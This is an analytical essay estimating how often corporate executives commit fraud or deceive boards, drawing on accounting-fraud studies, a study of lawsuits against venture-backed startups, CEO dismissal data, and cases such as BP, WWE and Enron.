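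In 2013, the finance scholar Tracy Yue Wang instead used one model to estimate both a company's tendency to cheat and a cheating company's tendency to get caught. Separating the two requires facts about companies that affect only one of them. For example, an unexpected slump in an industry may attract investigators without having influenced a decision to cheat two years earlier. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, object that the equations linking the two tendencies are "somewhat arbitrary". Wang's method performed better than their own when they simulated companies that followed those equations, but nobody knows whether real companies do.

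Hahn and colleagues explicitly state their beliefs about detection as a range of probabilities for each kind of company, and calculate how the estimate of fraud changes with them. They define cheating as anything that would lead to an SEC accounting release if the SEC knew of it. Dyck and colleagues report that this approach gives a prevalence of 15%, about twice their own estimate of 8% for the same kind of misconduct. Dyck and colleagues also infer a rate of 10% to 15% from the work of Wang and colleagues on companies selling shares for the first time.

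Stock option grants offer another clue to how much fraud goes undetected. An option is worth more if the company grants it on a day when the share price is low, and before 2005 few outsiders suspected that companies were choosing the date afterwards. A study by Bebchuk and colleagues, which Dyck and colleagues cite, estimated that 12% of listed companies gave their chief executive or directors suspiciously lucky grants between 1996 and 2005. This figure covers a decade, so it is not directly comparable with a yearly rate. It suggests that some executives will cheat when they see almost no chance of being caught, though most companies showed no sign of the practice.

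### What finance chiefs and company files reveal

A simpler approach is to ask the people who prepare the accounts. Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2014), in *The Misrepresentation of Earnings*, surveyed 375 finance chiefs and interviewed 12 more. Their answers suggest that about 20% of listed companies deliberately misrepresent their earnings in any given period, typically by about 10% of the reported figure. A third of these companies understate their earnings, perhaps so they can report higher earnings in a worse year.

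Writers on fraud often cite this survey, and Dyck and colleagues use it to support their claim that at least 12% of companies commit some fraud. But Dichev and colleagues asked about discretion within accounting rules. A finance chief who picks the most flattering permitted estimate of future bad debts would count, though this is usually legal. Some of this conduct may still be securities fraud, but the survey doesn't measure how much. The 20% is also an informed guess, because the finance chiefs were describing their impressions of companies in general, not their own conduct.

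*The frequency of corporate misconduct* (Soltes, 2019) draws on confidential records of internal investigations that three large multinational companies shared with Soltes. In 2017 the companies, with about 96,000 employees each, confirmed an average of 128 cases of misconduct per company, or more than two a week, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*. The average included 18 cases of bribery, 16 of accounting or reporting fraud and 94 of other misconduct, such as environmental violations and abuse of workers' rights.

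Almost none of this became public. None of the three companies appeared in that year's records of the Justice Department, the SEC or securities lawsuits. The broadest public database of corporate violations listed an average of two cases per company, or one for every 64 that the companies had confirmed themselves.

Three companies that volunteered their files are a small sample, so Soltes checked the figure against data from NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for thousands of companies. Its clients received 1.4 reports per 100 employees, which would mean 1,344 a year at a company of this size. About 18.5% of reports concerned corporate misconduct, and investigators confirmed half of all reports. Multiplying these gives 124 cases a year, very close to 128. The match makes it less likely that the three companies were unusually bad, though the calculation assumes that the hotline figures apply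 equally to companies of every size.

A company has only one chief executive, so others must have committed most of the 128 cases, and the total is not evidence against chief executives in particular. The rate is roughly one confirmed case for every 750 employees, and a typical case might involve a regional manager paying a bribe. The records may also be least complete for top executives, because internal investigators ultimately work for them. Soltes shows that companies know of a great deal of misconduct that outsiders never hear about, and that a company can have a clean public record despite dozens of confirmed offences in a year.

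### Where the methods agree

Every method that goes beyond public records finds much more misconduct than they contain. By most estimates, between 5% and 15% of listed American companies were engaged in serious misreporting or securities fraud at a given time. The Andersen comparison gives 5% to 10%, depending on which record and detection rate are used, and the statistical models give 10% to 15%.

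The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence because their methods are not fully independent. Several rely on the same SEC releases and restatements, often from the same years around 2000, so an error in those records would affect them all. In *Proxies and databases in financial misconduct research*, Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2017) compared the standard databases with 1,243 detailed case histories and showed that a study's results can depend on which database it uses.

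Under each method, rates also rise steeply as the conduct becomes milder. At any one time, perhaps one large company in ten is committing alleged securities fraud, and four in ten have accounts that would need correcting. A majority of chief executives may slightly distort reported earnings at some point in their tenure. At a company with 100,000 employees, somebody will almost certainly commit an offence this year.

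None of these methods directly measures how many chief executives knowingly lie to investors, but a rough estimate is possible for accounting fraud. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of the cases that Beasley and colleagues studied. If the same were true of the 8% of large companies in the table, the chief executive would be accused at about 6% of all large companies. The true share could well be lower, since the companies in the SEC cases were much smaller.

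## Lawsuits against venture-backed startups

OpenAI and Anthropic are still private, so the evidence from listed companies may not apply well to them. Venture-backed startups, which are young private companies funded by professional investors in exchange for shares, are in some ways a closer match. Startups are exempt from most disclosure rules, but a founder who lies to raise $5 million privately breaks the same federal fraud rules as a listed company that lies to the stock market.

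*Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents the first comprehensive sample of such cases, covering 614 American startups. Alexander Dyck also worked on the Andersen comparison.

Investors in private companies find it harder to sue as a group. Courts presume that people who buy a listed share at the market price have relied on the company's public statements, because the price reflects those statements. A private company's shares have no such price, so each investor must prove that they personally relied on the company's false statements. Fewer than 3% of the securities class actions the team examined involved private companies, so the team had to find most of its cases elsewhere.

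### Where the 614 cases came from

The team searched five sources for venture-backed companies and their founders, and found 2,305 companies with some allegation of fraud. It kept American companies founded in or after 2000 whose alleged fraud began before they listed on a stock exchange, or within two years of listing if the case was a class action. This left 614 companies, some of which appear in several sources.

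| Source | Cases |
|---|---|
| Securities class actions, excluding dismissed ones | 204 |
| Other lawsuits in the legal database Westlaw, excluding dismissed ones | 200 |
| SEC actions | 124 |
| Justice Department criminal cases | 77 |
| *Subtotal, counting each company once* | *512* |
| Westlaw lawsuits that a court dismissed or the plaintiff withdrew | 85 |
| Allegations or investigations found only in the news | 17 |
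| **Total** | **614** |

The team left out bribery, insider trading, antitrust and labour violations, and personal misconduct. It also left out suits by founders against their investors and disputes among investors.

The cases vary widely in strength. Charlie Javice sold her student-finance startup, Frank, to JPMorgan for $175 million after telling the bank that it had about 4.25 million users, when it had closer to 300,000. A court sentenced her to more than seven years in prison. The 614 cases also include unproven accusations. Investors in Spartan Micro accused its chief executive of hiding the company's financial distress, and the judge sent the dispute to private arbitration without considering whether the accusation was true.

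Dyck, Fang and colleagues include dismissed suits because private investors rarely sue without a serious grievance and judges often dismiss cases on procedural grounds. They exclude dismissed class actions, which law firms file more freely. Both choices are defensible, but they affect the count. Their earlier draft (2025) had 550 cases in its main sample and 907 after adding dismissed suits and news reports.

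Even the 512 stronger cases, which the paper calls "enforced", include lawsuits that were still in progress. Only about half of the class actions had settled, and 32 of the 77 criminal cases had led to a prison sentence. The search seems to have found most of the well-known cases, since the sample contains 19 of the 24 eligible cases in a digest of startup litigation.

### How common detected fraud is

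Of startups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% had been accused of fraud at some point, as had 1% of those that had raised at least $1 million. Many of the companies were still young, so these shares will grow as more cases emerge.

The share of companies committing a fraud in a given year is much lower. In the $10 million group, it rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021 and averaged 0.48%, counting only frauds that later came to light. The paper calls this average comparable to the rate at listed companies, but it is half the lowest estimate the paper cites for them, 0.96%. The rates are comparable only if frauds are harder to detect at startups, which is likely, but the paper doesn't measure this.

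The estimated rate of fraud depends heavily on the share of frauds that come to light, which is unknown for startups. If a third came to light, as the Andersen comparison suggests for large listed companies, about 1.5% of these startups would be committing fraud at any time. If only about one in 20 came to light, the rate would be 10%, the same as the estimate for large listed companies.

Dyck, Fang and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that the increase since 2003 merely reflects stricter enforcement. Over the same period, the rate fell among companies owned by private equity funds and was flat or falling among listed companies. Some of the increase may still be an artefact of the sample. It contains only companies founded since 2000, so in 2003 none of them was more than about three years old, and few had had time to begin a long fraud. The final year, 2021, is also unusual because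 it was a boom year for listings, and the paper dates the frauds alleged in class actions to the year a company listed.

### The Y Combinator count

A much rougher count, prompted by the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gives a similar figure. It covers 3,951 startups that went through Y Combinator, an American programme that funds and advises new companies. Five of them, or about 0.1%, had closed or suffered substantial damage because of alleged fraud. Three of the five had been worth more than $100 million. Roughly 400 Y Combinator companies had reached that value, so the rate among them was just under 1%. Allowing for missed cases, the estimate is that 1% to 2% of companies worth more than $100 million have faced serious allegations.

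The rate among Y Combinator's most valuable companies is close to 1.85% partly by coincidence. A company worth $100 million is usually bigger than one that has raised $10 million, and *Venture Fraud* finds more cases among bigger companies. The rate was 1.2% for startups that raised $5 million to $10 million in their first round and 2.4% for those that raised $50 million to $100 million. Applying the same methods to Y Combinator's most valuable companies should therefore give a rate above 1.85%.

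It is probably lower because it includes only allegations that seriously damaged a business, while the 614 cases include dismissed suits and class actions that companies easily survived. A quick search of news reports will also miss cases that a team can find in court databases. With only three cases, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.2%.

The 0.1% figure for all Y Combinator companies is a poor measure of their honesty, because most are too small to be worth suing or writing about.

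### The test on newly listed companies

Fraud at startups is hard to compare with fraud at other companies because outsiders watch some companies much more closely than others. Dyck, Fang and colleagues reduce this problem by studying companies that have just listed on a stock exchange. These companies must all publish detailed accounts, and specialist law firms start to watch their share prices. Fraud is therefore more likely to be discovered, and the chance of discovery should be similar whether or not a company had venture backing. Fraud discovered soon after listing also probably reflects how the company was run while it was private.

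In a sample of 4,094 companies that went public between 2002 and 2023, 8.6% of venture-backed companies faced a class action alleging deception, compared with 3.4% of the others. These figures count only suits that no court dismissed and in which the alleged deception began within two years of going public.

The team then compared companies in the same industry and year, adjusting for their size and growth before listing. Of the 1,707 companies with the necessary accounts available, 8.1% had faced a suit. Venture-backed companies were 4.4 percentage points more likely to face one.

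The paper's summary describes venture-backed companies as 54% more likely to face fraud charges because the 4.4-point gap is 54% of the 8.1% average. This understates the difference, since the average includes the venture-backed companies themselves. If half of the 1,707 companies had venture backing, the rates would be about 10.3% with it and 5.9% without, making venture-backed companies about 75% more likely to face a suit.

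Even with similar scrutiny, these suits are an imperfect measure of dishonesty. Venture-backed companies often sell new products in untested markets, so their shares may crash more often and attract more class actions even if nobody has lied. About two-fifths of the class actions among the 614 cases also rely on a law about misleading listing documents, under which a company can be liable without intending to deceive. The paper also reports a check that counts only suits settled for at least $3 million, but its results are identical to the main ones in every digit. This must be a copying error, so the check provides no reassurance.

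The gap was 4.5 points for companies that listed from 2002 to 2012 and 4.3 points for those that listed later. Only the later figure is statistically significant, but that is because the earlier period has just 501 companies. These estimates don't support the further argument by Dyck, Fang and colleagues that the gap comes mainly from 2013 to 2023, when founders had gained power at investors' expense.

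### Founder control, crowded ownership and hot markets

Venture investors have traditionally sat on startups' boards and replaced founders who performed badly. Competition for promising startups has weakened investors' position. Research cited in *Venture Fraud* found that investors controlled 60% of boards after the second round of funding in 2003, but only 25% in 2013.

To see whether such changes are associated with more fraud, the team followed 78,852 startups from founding until a fraud began or the company closed, went public or was acquired. It recorded 519 alleged frauds, with about seven in 10,000 startups beginning one in an average year. The table shows how much the yearly chance differs from that average for startups that have a given feature but are otherwise similar.

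| Feature of the startup | Difference in the yearly chance that a fraud begins |
|---|---|
| Founders control the board | 88% higher |
| Investors own 10 percentage points less of the company | 22% higher |
| One more investor | 8.4% higher |
| Share of investors who are not independent venture funds is 10 points larger | 8.4% higher |
| One founder instead of several | 18% higher |
| Share of founders who have started a company before is 10 points larger | 3.1% higher |

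A board counts as founder-controlled if founders and other executives hold more than half the seats, or if they hold exactly half and investors hold fewer. The 88% increase is from a very low rate and amounts to about six more frauds a year per 10,000 startups.

Extra investors may weaken supervision because each has less to gain from watching the founder and can hope that another will do it. Contract terms can also give founders more reason to gamble. Some investors insist on getting back more than they put in before the founders receive anything, so the founders profit only if the company does very well. Startups that had raised a larger share of their money on such terms were more likely to begin a fraud.

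The result for founder control is weaker for companies that stay private. When the researchers excluded class actions, the 88% figure fell to about 47% and was only marginally significant. Board data was also missing for almost three-quarters of the yearly observations. Among newly listed venture-backed companies, a suit was 42% more likely when founders controlled the board and 80% more likely when shares had unequal votes.

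Startups that raised their first money in a hot market were also more likely to be accused of fraud later. The paper measures a market's heat by how highly investors valued young companies in the same industry and year, relative to the money those companies had raised. When this measure was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a later alleged fraud was 27% higher. Investors competing for deals may check founders less carefully and accept weaker rights.

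A company's own valuation is the strongest predictor. By the paper's figures, doubling it adds about 13 frauds a year per 10,000 startups, more than twice the increase for founder control. High valuations may put founders under pressure to justify them, but valuable companies are also more attractive to sue. *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* (Epstein, 2026) describes research by Abe Cable and Emily Strauss, who found that about 25% of active venture capital firms were involved in at least one lawsuit between 2014 and 2025. Cable and Strauss think this is partly because plaintiffs look for defendants who can pay. The same motive could explain many of the extra cases at highly valued startups.

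### Do these findings show that founder control causes fraud?

Dyck, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions show only correlation. A founder who intends to deceive investors may insist on controlling the board. Investors may also give up control most readily to founders who report spectacular results, including those who fabricated them. In either case, taking away the founder's control would prevent less fraud than the 88% suggests.

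The team tried to rule out some of these explanations by comparing the same company in different years. This accounts for any trait that stays constant, such as a founder's basic honesty, and founder control still predicted when a fraud would begin. The comparison can't rule out explanations that involve changes over time, such as a run of suspiciously good results that brings the founder more power.

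The comparison is less convincing for the number of investors. Startups usually gain investors as they grow, and each fraudulent company leaves the data in the year its fraud begins. Its number of investors will therefore tend to be highest in that year, even if the investors had nothing to do with the fraud.

Two other tests are meant to isolate causes. One uses the amount of venture capital available in a company's home state around its founding, which affects its chance of getting venture backing but supposedly has no other connection to fraud. The other uses money flowing into buyout funds, which tends to rise and fall with the supply of venture capital. Both give implausibly large effects. The first implies that venture backing raises the chance of a suit after listing by 19 percentage points, when the average chance in that sample was 11%. The second raises the estimated effect of a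 hot market from 27% to 139%. States with plentiful venture capital, such as California, also have different industries and lawyers, so the first test's result may partly reflect those differences.

The paper's best-known finding is that governance variables, such as board control and the number of investors, predict fraud 5.6 times as well as founder characteristics. *Venture capital has a fraud problem*, a summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute, concludes, "The problem is not mainly who founders are." The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because the governance variables explain 0.016% of the variation in when and where frauds begin, and the founder characteristics explain 0.003%. Neither set can identify which startups will commit fraud.

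The founder characteristics were also limited to age, gender, education, earlier startups and whether the founder worked alone. None of these measures honesty, greed or willingness to take risks with other people's money. The finding shows that a founder's CV predicts fraud poorly, but a founder's character could still matter a lot.

### What happens to accused founders

The team also checked whether an accusation damages a founder's career by matching each accused founder with one who had not been accused. The two were of the same gender and similar in age, worked in the same sector, had started the same number of companies and had spent the same time at their current one. Either both or neither had attended a top university.

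Over the next six years, accused founders started new venture-backed companies at least as often as their matches. The estimated difference was 0.007 more companies a year, compared with an average of 0.043, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a large drop. In a summary for ECGI, the team described the accused founders as "completely unharmed".

That conclusion is too strong, because the matching did not account for how successful the founders' companies were. Accused founders tended to run more valuable startups, and about a third of the 614 had gone public. Such founders would normally find it easier than their matches to raise money again, so the accusations could have hurt them even if both groups did equally well. The accused founders also include both people convicted of fraud and people whose accusers lost in court. Investors may have looked into some of the accusations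 and rightly dismissed them.

Even so, if investors readily fund founders who have faced fraud allegations, their backing of an AI company is weak evidence that its head is honest.

### AI startups accused of fraud

Most alleged startup frauds concern finances rather than technology. Of the SEC cases among the 614, 70% involved false claims about finances and 24% false claims about a product, as at the blood-testing company Theranos.

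The clearest recent case of allegedly fake AI is nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any website. The U.S. Department of Justice charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud after the company raised more than $40 million. Prosecutors allege that call-centre workers in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. According to Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*, the indictment put the app's real automation rate at "effectively zero". In December 2025, MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* reported that Saniger had pleaded not guilty and was free on a $250,000 bond that allowed him to live in Spain.

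A frontier AI company would struggle to commit this kind of fraud, because millions of people use its models and competitors test them. It could more easily mislead people about things outsiders can't check, such as internal safety tests, future revenue or the capabilities of unreleased models.

Other prosecutions of AI startups involve more traditional accusations. In 2025, prosecutors charged Alexander Beckman, the head of the chatbot company GameOn, and a co-defendant. According to Epstein, they are accused of inflating claims about business performance and commercial success. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *U.S. v. Alexander Beckman et al, 25-CR-00012 RFL*, the parties may resolve the case with guilty pleas, and the next hearing is in September 2027. *Venture Fraud* nevertheless includes GameOn among its criminal cases and describes them all as resolved in the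 government's favour.

In another case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) announced the indictment of Joanna Smith-Griffin for securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. She too is presumed innocent unless convicted. Her case came too late to be included in the 614.

Some false statements never lead to a case. Epstein notes that Roy Lee, the chief executive of the AI startup Cluely, admitted in 2026 that a widely reported figure of $7 million in annual recurring revenue was untrue. If nobody sues or investigates, a count based on lawsuits will miss such a statement, even if it was securities fraud.

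## Dismissal records: how often boards remove chief executives for misconduct

A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive without proving intent in court, so it can act on misconduct that never leads to a lawsuit, including lies to the board itself. Dismissal records capture little of this misconduct, however, because companies often don't say why a chief executive left.

The most recent large count, exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), covers the Russell 3000, an index of the 3,000 largest listed American companies. From 2017 to 2025, 2,705 chief executives left these companies, excluding interim chiefs and departures caused by mergers, takeovers or spin-offs. Of the 2,705, 44 (1.6%) left amid allegations of misconduct.

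| Alleged conduct | Departures |
|---|---|
| Relationships with employees | 7 |
| Disrespectful behaviour | 6 |
| Breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in the company's interest) | 4 |
| Employee matters, not further specified | 4 |
| Workplace culture | 3 |
| Sexual misconduct | 2 |
| Bribery, private tax fraud, inappropriate comments, domestic violence | 1 each |
| Unspecified violations of company standards | 14 |

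None of the listed categories is fraud against investors. The closest are the four breaches of fiduciary duty, the bribery case and the tax case, though the 14 unspecified violations could include others.

The 1.6% is a share of departures. To estimate a sitting chief executive's risk of losing the job over misconduct, we can divide the 44 cases by the number of company-years in the index. Three thousand companies over nine years make 27,000 company-years, so the risk is about 0.16% a year, or one in 600. Over the average tenure of 8.6 years, it comes to about 1.4%.

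Thirteen of the 44 departures came in 2018, at the height of the MeToo movement against sexual harassment. The other eight years averaged about four. The number probably rose because victims came forward and boards acted on conduct they would previously have tolerated. Misconduct itself is unlikely to have tripled that year.

### Why other counts are higher

Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, used press coverage and company filings to classify 4,141 departures. They attributed 870 to poor performance and 153 to behavioural or policy problems, which range from cheating on expenses to charges by the SEC. The published counts don't separate legal violations from other problems in that category. The team's later version, *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021, updated October 2024), adds the years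 1992–1999 and 2019–2023.

Two other counts are best known for their 2018 figures. *CEO Succession Practices* (Tonello, 2019) describes research by the Conference Board, a business research group, on the large American companies in the S&P 500 index. PwC's *CEO turnover at record high* (2019) covers the 2,500 largest listed companies worldwide and reports that 39% of forced departures in 2018 followed ethical lapses, up from 26% in 2017. Daily Herald (2019) gives the number of forced departures in 2018 as 89, so about 35 chief executives were forced out after ethical lapses.

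The table puts the four counts on the same footing. The yearly rates, and some of the shares, are calculations from the published totals.

| Count | Companies and period | Removals for misconduct | Share of forced departures | Share of all departures | Yearly rate per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exechange | Russell 3000, 2017–2025 | 44 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Gentry and colleagues | S&P 1500, 2000–2018 | 153 | 15% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
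| Tonello | S&P 500, 2018 | 5 | over 40% | 8% | 1.0% |
| PwC | 2,500 largest worldwide, 2018 | 35 | 39% | 8% | 1.4% |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of denominator. The 35 removals behind PwC's 39% amount to 8% of all departures that year and affected 1.4% of the companies. The rate also varies by year. The Conference Board found one removal for personal misconduct in the S&P 500 from 2013 to 2017. Adding the five from 2018 gives six in six years, or 0.2% of companies a year, close to exechange's rate.

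The definition of misconduct also differs between the counts. PwC includes removals after scandals caused by other employees, and lists environmental disasters among its examples, so some of its 35 chief executives may have done nothing dishonest. The Conference Board's five cases exclude financial wrongdoing. Gentry and colleagues include it. Their two highest yearly totals are 13 in 2002, just after Enron collapsed, and 15 in 2006, when many companies were correcting their accounts because of backdated stock options.

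Even researchers who use similar definitions often classify the same departure differently. Gentry and colleagues compared their data with three earlier datasets and found disagreement in 10% to 25% of cases about whether the departure was a dismissal. One dataset recorded a routine succession at the payroll company Automatic Data Processing, although police had arrested the chief executive on a domestic violence charge days before he left. In others, researchers assumed that nobody over 64 had been forced out, or that a chief executive who stayed on the board had left willingly.

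The Conference Board avoids such judgements by using a formula. It treats a departure as forced if the chief executive is under 64 and the company's shares have performed in the bottom quarter of the index, after adjusting for industry. A chief executive fired for harassment at a thriving company would not meet that test. Tonello's figures are also inconsistent. He says that the five misconduct cases were among 12 forced departures in 2018, but elsewhere gives a forced rate of 30.5%, or 18 of the 59 departures. With 18 forced departures, the misconduct share would fall from over 40% to 28%.

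All four counts cover only listed companies, so they leave out OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman in 2023, which the company reversed within days.

### Quiet exits

American securities rules require a listed company to announce within four business days that its chief executive has left, but exechange notes that the SEC does not explicitly require it to say why. If the chief executive also leaves the board over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must briefly describe the disagreement, but the SEC doesn't specify how much detail to give. About 31% of the announcements in exechange's data gave no reason for the departure.

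Boards also have a financial reason to be discreet. A chief executive dismissed "for cause", meaning for serious misconduct, normally gets no severance pay (Fortune, 2025). But the employment contract defines cause, the standard of proof is often strict, and the chief executive may sue. A negotiated resignation may cost the company some severance pay, but it avoids a public fight over what happened. exechange quotes one company whose board considered termination "with or without cause", then accepted its chief executive's resignation and paid him to help with the transition.

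Sometimes a chief executive's resignation is later reported to have been a dismissal. In September 2023 the founder of the legal software company CS Disco resigned as chief executive. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that he had been ousted amid allegations of sexual misconduct (Royle, 2023, *Bombshell report claims the 39-year-old Harvard Law prodigy*). Without that report, outsiders would have known only that he had resigned.

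Broader tallies of American chief executives, which include private companies and non-profits, contain even fewer admitted cases. Fortune (2024) reports that roughly 2,000 chief executives left during most of 2024, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Seven left after allegations of professional misconduct, three after allegations of sexual misconduct, and 496 with no reason given. The firm's *October CEO Turnover Report* (2025) attributes only three departures from January to October 2025 to alleged professional misconduct.

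A small amount of hidden misconduct would greatly raise the estimates. About 830 departures, or 31% of those announced, came without a stated reason. If one in ten of those concealed misconduct, the misconduct total would rise from 44 to about 127, and the yearly rate from 0.16% to almost 0.5%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but nothing in the data rules it out.

People inside companies may give franker answers. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) by NACD, an association of company directors, 3.3% of 150 respondents named ethical concerns as a main reason for their company's latest change of chief executive. Excluding companies with no recent change, the share was five of 132, or 3.8%, compared with 1.6% in exechange's data. Five cases are too few to establish that the true share is higher.

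### Misconduct that boards tolerate

Boards often keep a chief executive even after misconduct becomes public. *Explaining CEO Retention in Misreporting Firms* (Beneish, Marshall and Yang, 2016) covers 427 chief executives of companies whose misreporting the researchers classed as intentional. Of these, 244 (57%) kept their jobs after the market discovered the misreporting.

Estimates of how many chief executives lose their jobs vary with the severity of the case and how long researchers follow it. Beneish and colleagues cite studies with rates ranging from 29% among founders to 88% among chief executives whom the SEC had named in court filings. They argue that directors weigh the cost of finding an equally able successor against the lawsuits and lost reputation that keeping the incumbent may bring. Personal ties also seem to matter. Boards were about 15% more likely to keep a chief executive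 if outside directors had also sold unusual amounts of stock while the accounts were wrong. Boards may have become less tolerant since those cases. In *CEO Dismissals and Financial Restatements*, Gao, Guo and Yao (2024) found that the link between restatements and dismissal grew stronger in the later years of their 2000–2018 sample.

Aaron Hill and colleagues compared 59 personal scandals with 324 financial ones at listed companies between 1997 and 2020. University of Florida's *CEOs 5 times more likely to survive fraud than a personal scandal* reports that chief executives were five times as likely to be fired over a personal scandal as over a financial one. This can't be a ratio of percentages, because about half of those in financial scandals also lost their jobs, according to University of Denver's *Personal scandals sink CEOs faster than financial fraud, research shows* (2025). It is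 probably a ratio of odds, which would mean that about 83% lost their jobs after personal scandals. Hill attributes the difference to chief executives being able to blame someone else for false accounts but not for an affair with a subordinate.

This helps explain why so few of exechange's 44 cases involve financial dishonesty. Dismissal records over-represent the misconduct that boards find hardest to excuse, which is mostly not the kind that worries investors or regulators.

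It also means that keeping the job is weak evidence of a chief executive's honesty. Suppose that a third of accounting frauds come to light, as the Andersen comparison suggests, and that boards then remove 43% of the chief executives. Only about one fraud in seven would end in a removal. Someone who thought there was a 6% chance that a chief executive was involved in accounting fraud should lower that only to about 5% after learning that the person had kept the job.

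Removal isn't proof of guilt either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Boards Use Auditor-Provided, Non-Public Information in Overseeing Management* (2022) points out that a public accounting scandal reflects badly on the directors too, which gives them a reason to shift the blame. Some boards may protect themselves by dismissing a chief executive who knew nothing about the fraud.

### How a chief executive misleads a board

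Outside directors have other jobs and depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about the company. In the model in *Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2024), the chief executive finds a project, gathers information about it and decides whether to bring it to the board. The directors can approve or reject only the projects that reach them. A chief executive can therefore mislead a board just by leaving things out.

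Boards have other sources, such as auditors, whistleblowers and outside lawyers. Two recent cases show how a chief executive can get past them.

In May 2022 the board of the oil company BP received an anonymous tip about chief executive Bernard Looney's personal relationships with colleagues. The board reviewed the allegations with outside lawyers. According to BP's statement, which The Independent printed in full, Looney disclosed a small number of relationships from before he became chief executive, and the board found no breach of the company's code of conduct. At the board's request, he then gave assurances about his past relationships and future behaviour.

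Further allegations reached the board the next year. Looney resigned in September 2023 and accepted that he had not been "fully transparent" (The Irish Times, *Bernard Looney resigns as BP chief over 'past relationships with colleagues'*, 2023). In December the board concluded that he had "knowingly misled" it and dismissed him for serious misconduct. No court made that finding. BusinessLIVE (2023) puts his lost pay at £32.4 million, 87% of it from the resignation and only 10% from the dismissal.

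The first review failed because it relied on Looney to supply the missing facts about himself. The board learned more only because someone else came forward.

The other case involved the company's accounts. Vince McMahon, then chief executive of World Wrestling Entertainment (WWE), signed agreements in 2019 and 2022 to pay two women $7.5 million and $3 million. In return, the women agreed to keep quiet about a relationship with him or allegations against him, and to give up possible claims against him and WWE. The SEC's *Vince McMahon, Former CEO of WWE, Charged for Failure to Disclose* (2025) states that he signed for both himself and the company but didn't tell the board or WWE's lawyers and accountants. Cooley PubCo (2025) adds that his attorney kept the agreements and they were never recorded in the company's books.

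Auditors ask senior executives to sign letters confirming that they have disclosed everything relevant, and the SEC found that McMahon also left both agreements out of his letters to WWE's auditor. As a result, WWE overstated its 2018 profit by about 8% and its 2021 profit by 1.7%. The board learned of the agreements in April 2022, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), and McMahon resigned as chief executive that June. He settled with the SEC in January 2025 without admitting or denying its findings, paying a $400,000 penalty and returning about $1.3 million to WWE.

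No study appears to have counted how often chief executives deceive their boards. Researchers would have to compare what the executives knew with what they told the directors, and companies rarely release records of either. If a board accepts false assurances and nobody sends a second tip, even the directors don't know they were deceived.

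## Enron, Theranos, FTX and Wirecard: what the cases share

When a company collapses, courts and investigators can demand the emails, minutes and bank records that boards normally keep private. The evidence from Enron, Theranos, FTX and Wirecard therefore shows, in far more detail than dismissal records do, what executives told the people who were supposed to supervise them. Juries have convicted leaders of Enron, Theranos and FTX. Wirecard's former chief executive is still on trial and denies the charges.

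### Enron

Enron began as a pipeline company and grew into a trader of energy contracts. By 2001 it was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States. Its trading business depended on cheap credit, so its executives wanted accounts that showed little debt and steady profits. They produced such accounts partly by dealing with entities that only appeared to be independent of Enron.

*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), commissioned by Enron's board, describes how the company kept debts off its balance sheet. The accounting rules of the time allowed a company to leave out a separate entity's debts if an independent owner controlled the entity and had put money equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets at real risk. Enron couldn't find such an owner for an early entity called Chewco. It financed Chewco almost entirely with debt and left it off the balance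 sheet anyway. From 1999 the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, supplied the supposedly outside money through two partnerships that he managed and partly owned.

The most damaging deals involved entities called the Raptors. Enron owned stakes in other companies and should have reported losses when those stakes lost value. Instead, it offset the losses with the Raptors' promises to cover them. If a stake fell from $100 million to $60 million, a Raptor would owe Enron $40 million, which Enron would record as a gain, leaving its reported profit unchanged. But the Raptors' main asset was Enron's own stock, which Enron had given them, so no outsider had taken on the risk. If Enron's shares fell at the same time as the stakes, the Raptors could not pay.

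Both fell in late 2000 and 2001. The Raptors accounted for $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. Enron supported them with more than $800 million of contracts for its own shares, then shut them down in September 2001. Powers and colleagues concluded that deals of this kind had inflated earnings by almost $1 billion over about a year. Corrections for Chewco and another early entity removed a further $508 million, or 19%, from the profits Enron had reported for 1997 to 2000.

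These deals deceived investors and lenders, and to some extent the directors. Fastow made at least $30 million from his partnerships, far more than he had led the board to expect. One investment of $25,000 brought him $4.5 million in about two months.

Enron's board should have stopped the fraud and was well qualified to do so. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes directors with considerable expertise in accounting and complex finance. The chairman of the audit committee, which oversees a company's accounts, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. In February 1999, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, told the committee that some of the company's accounting was "at the edge" of acceptable practice. No member objected or asked for a second opinion.

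The board also knew that Fastow would be on both sides of the partnership deals. It approved the arrangement three times, on the understanding that other senior executives would review each deal. According to Powers and colleagues, the reviewers did much less than the board believed. Jeffrey Skilling, the company's president and later its chief executive, appears to have taken almost no part in the reviews. Nobody asked Fastow how much he was earning from the partnerships until October 2001, after newspapers had begun to write about them.

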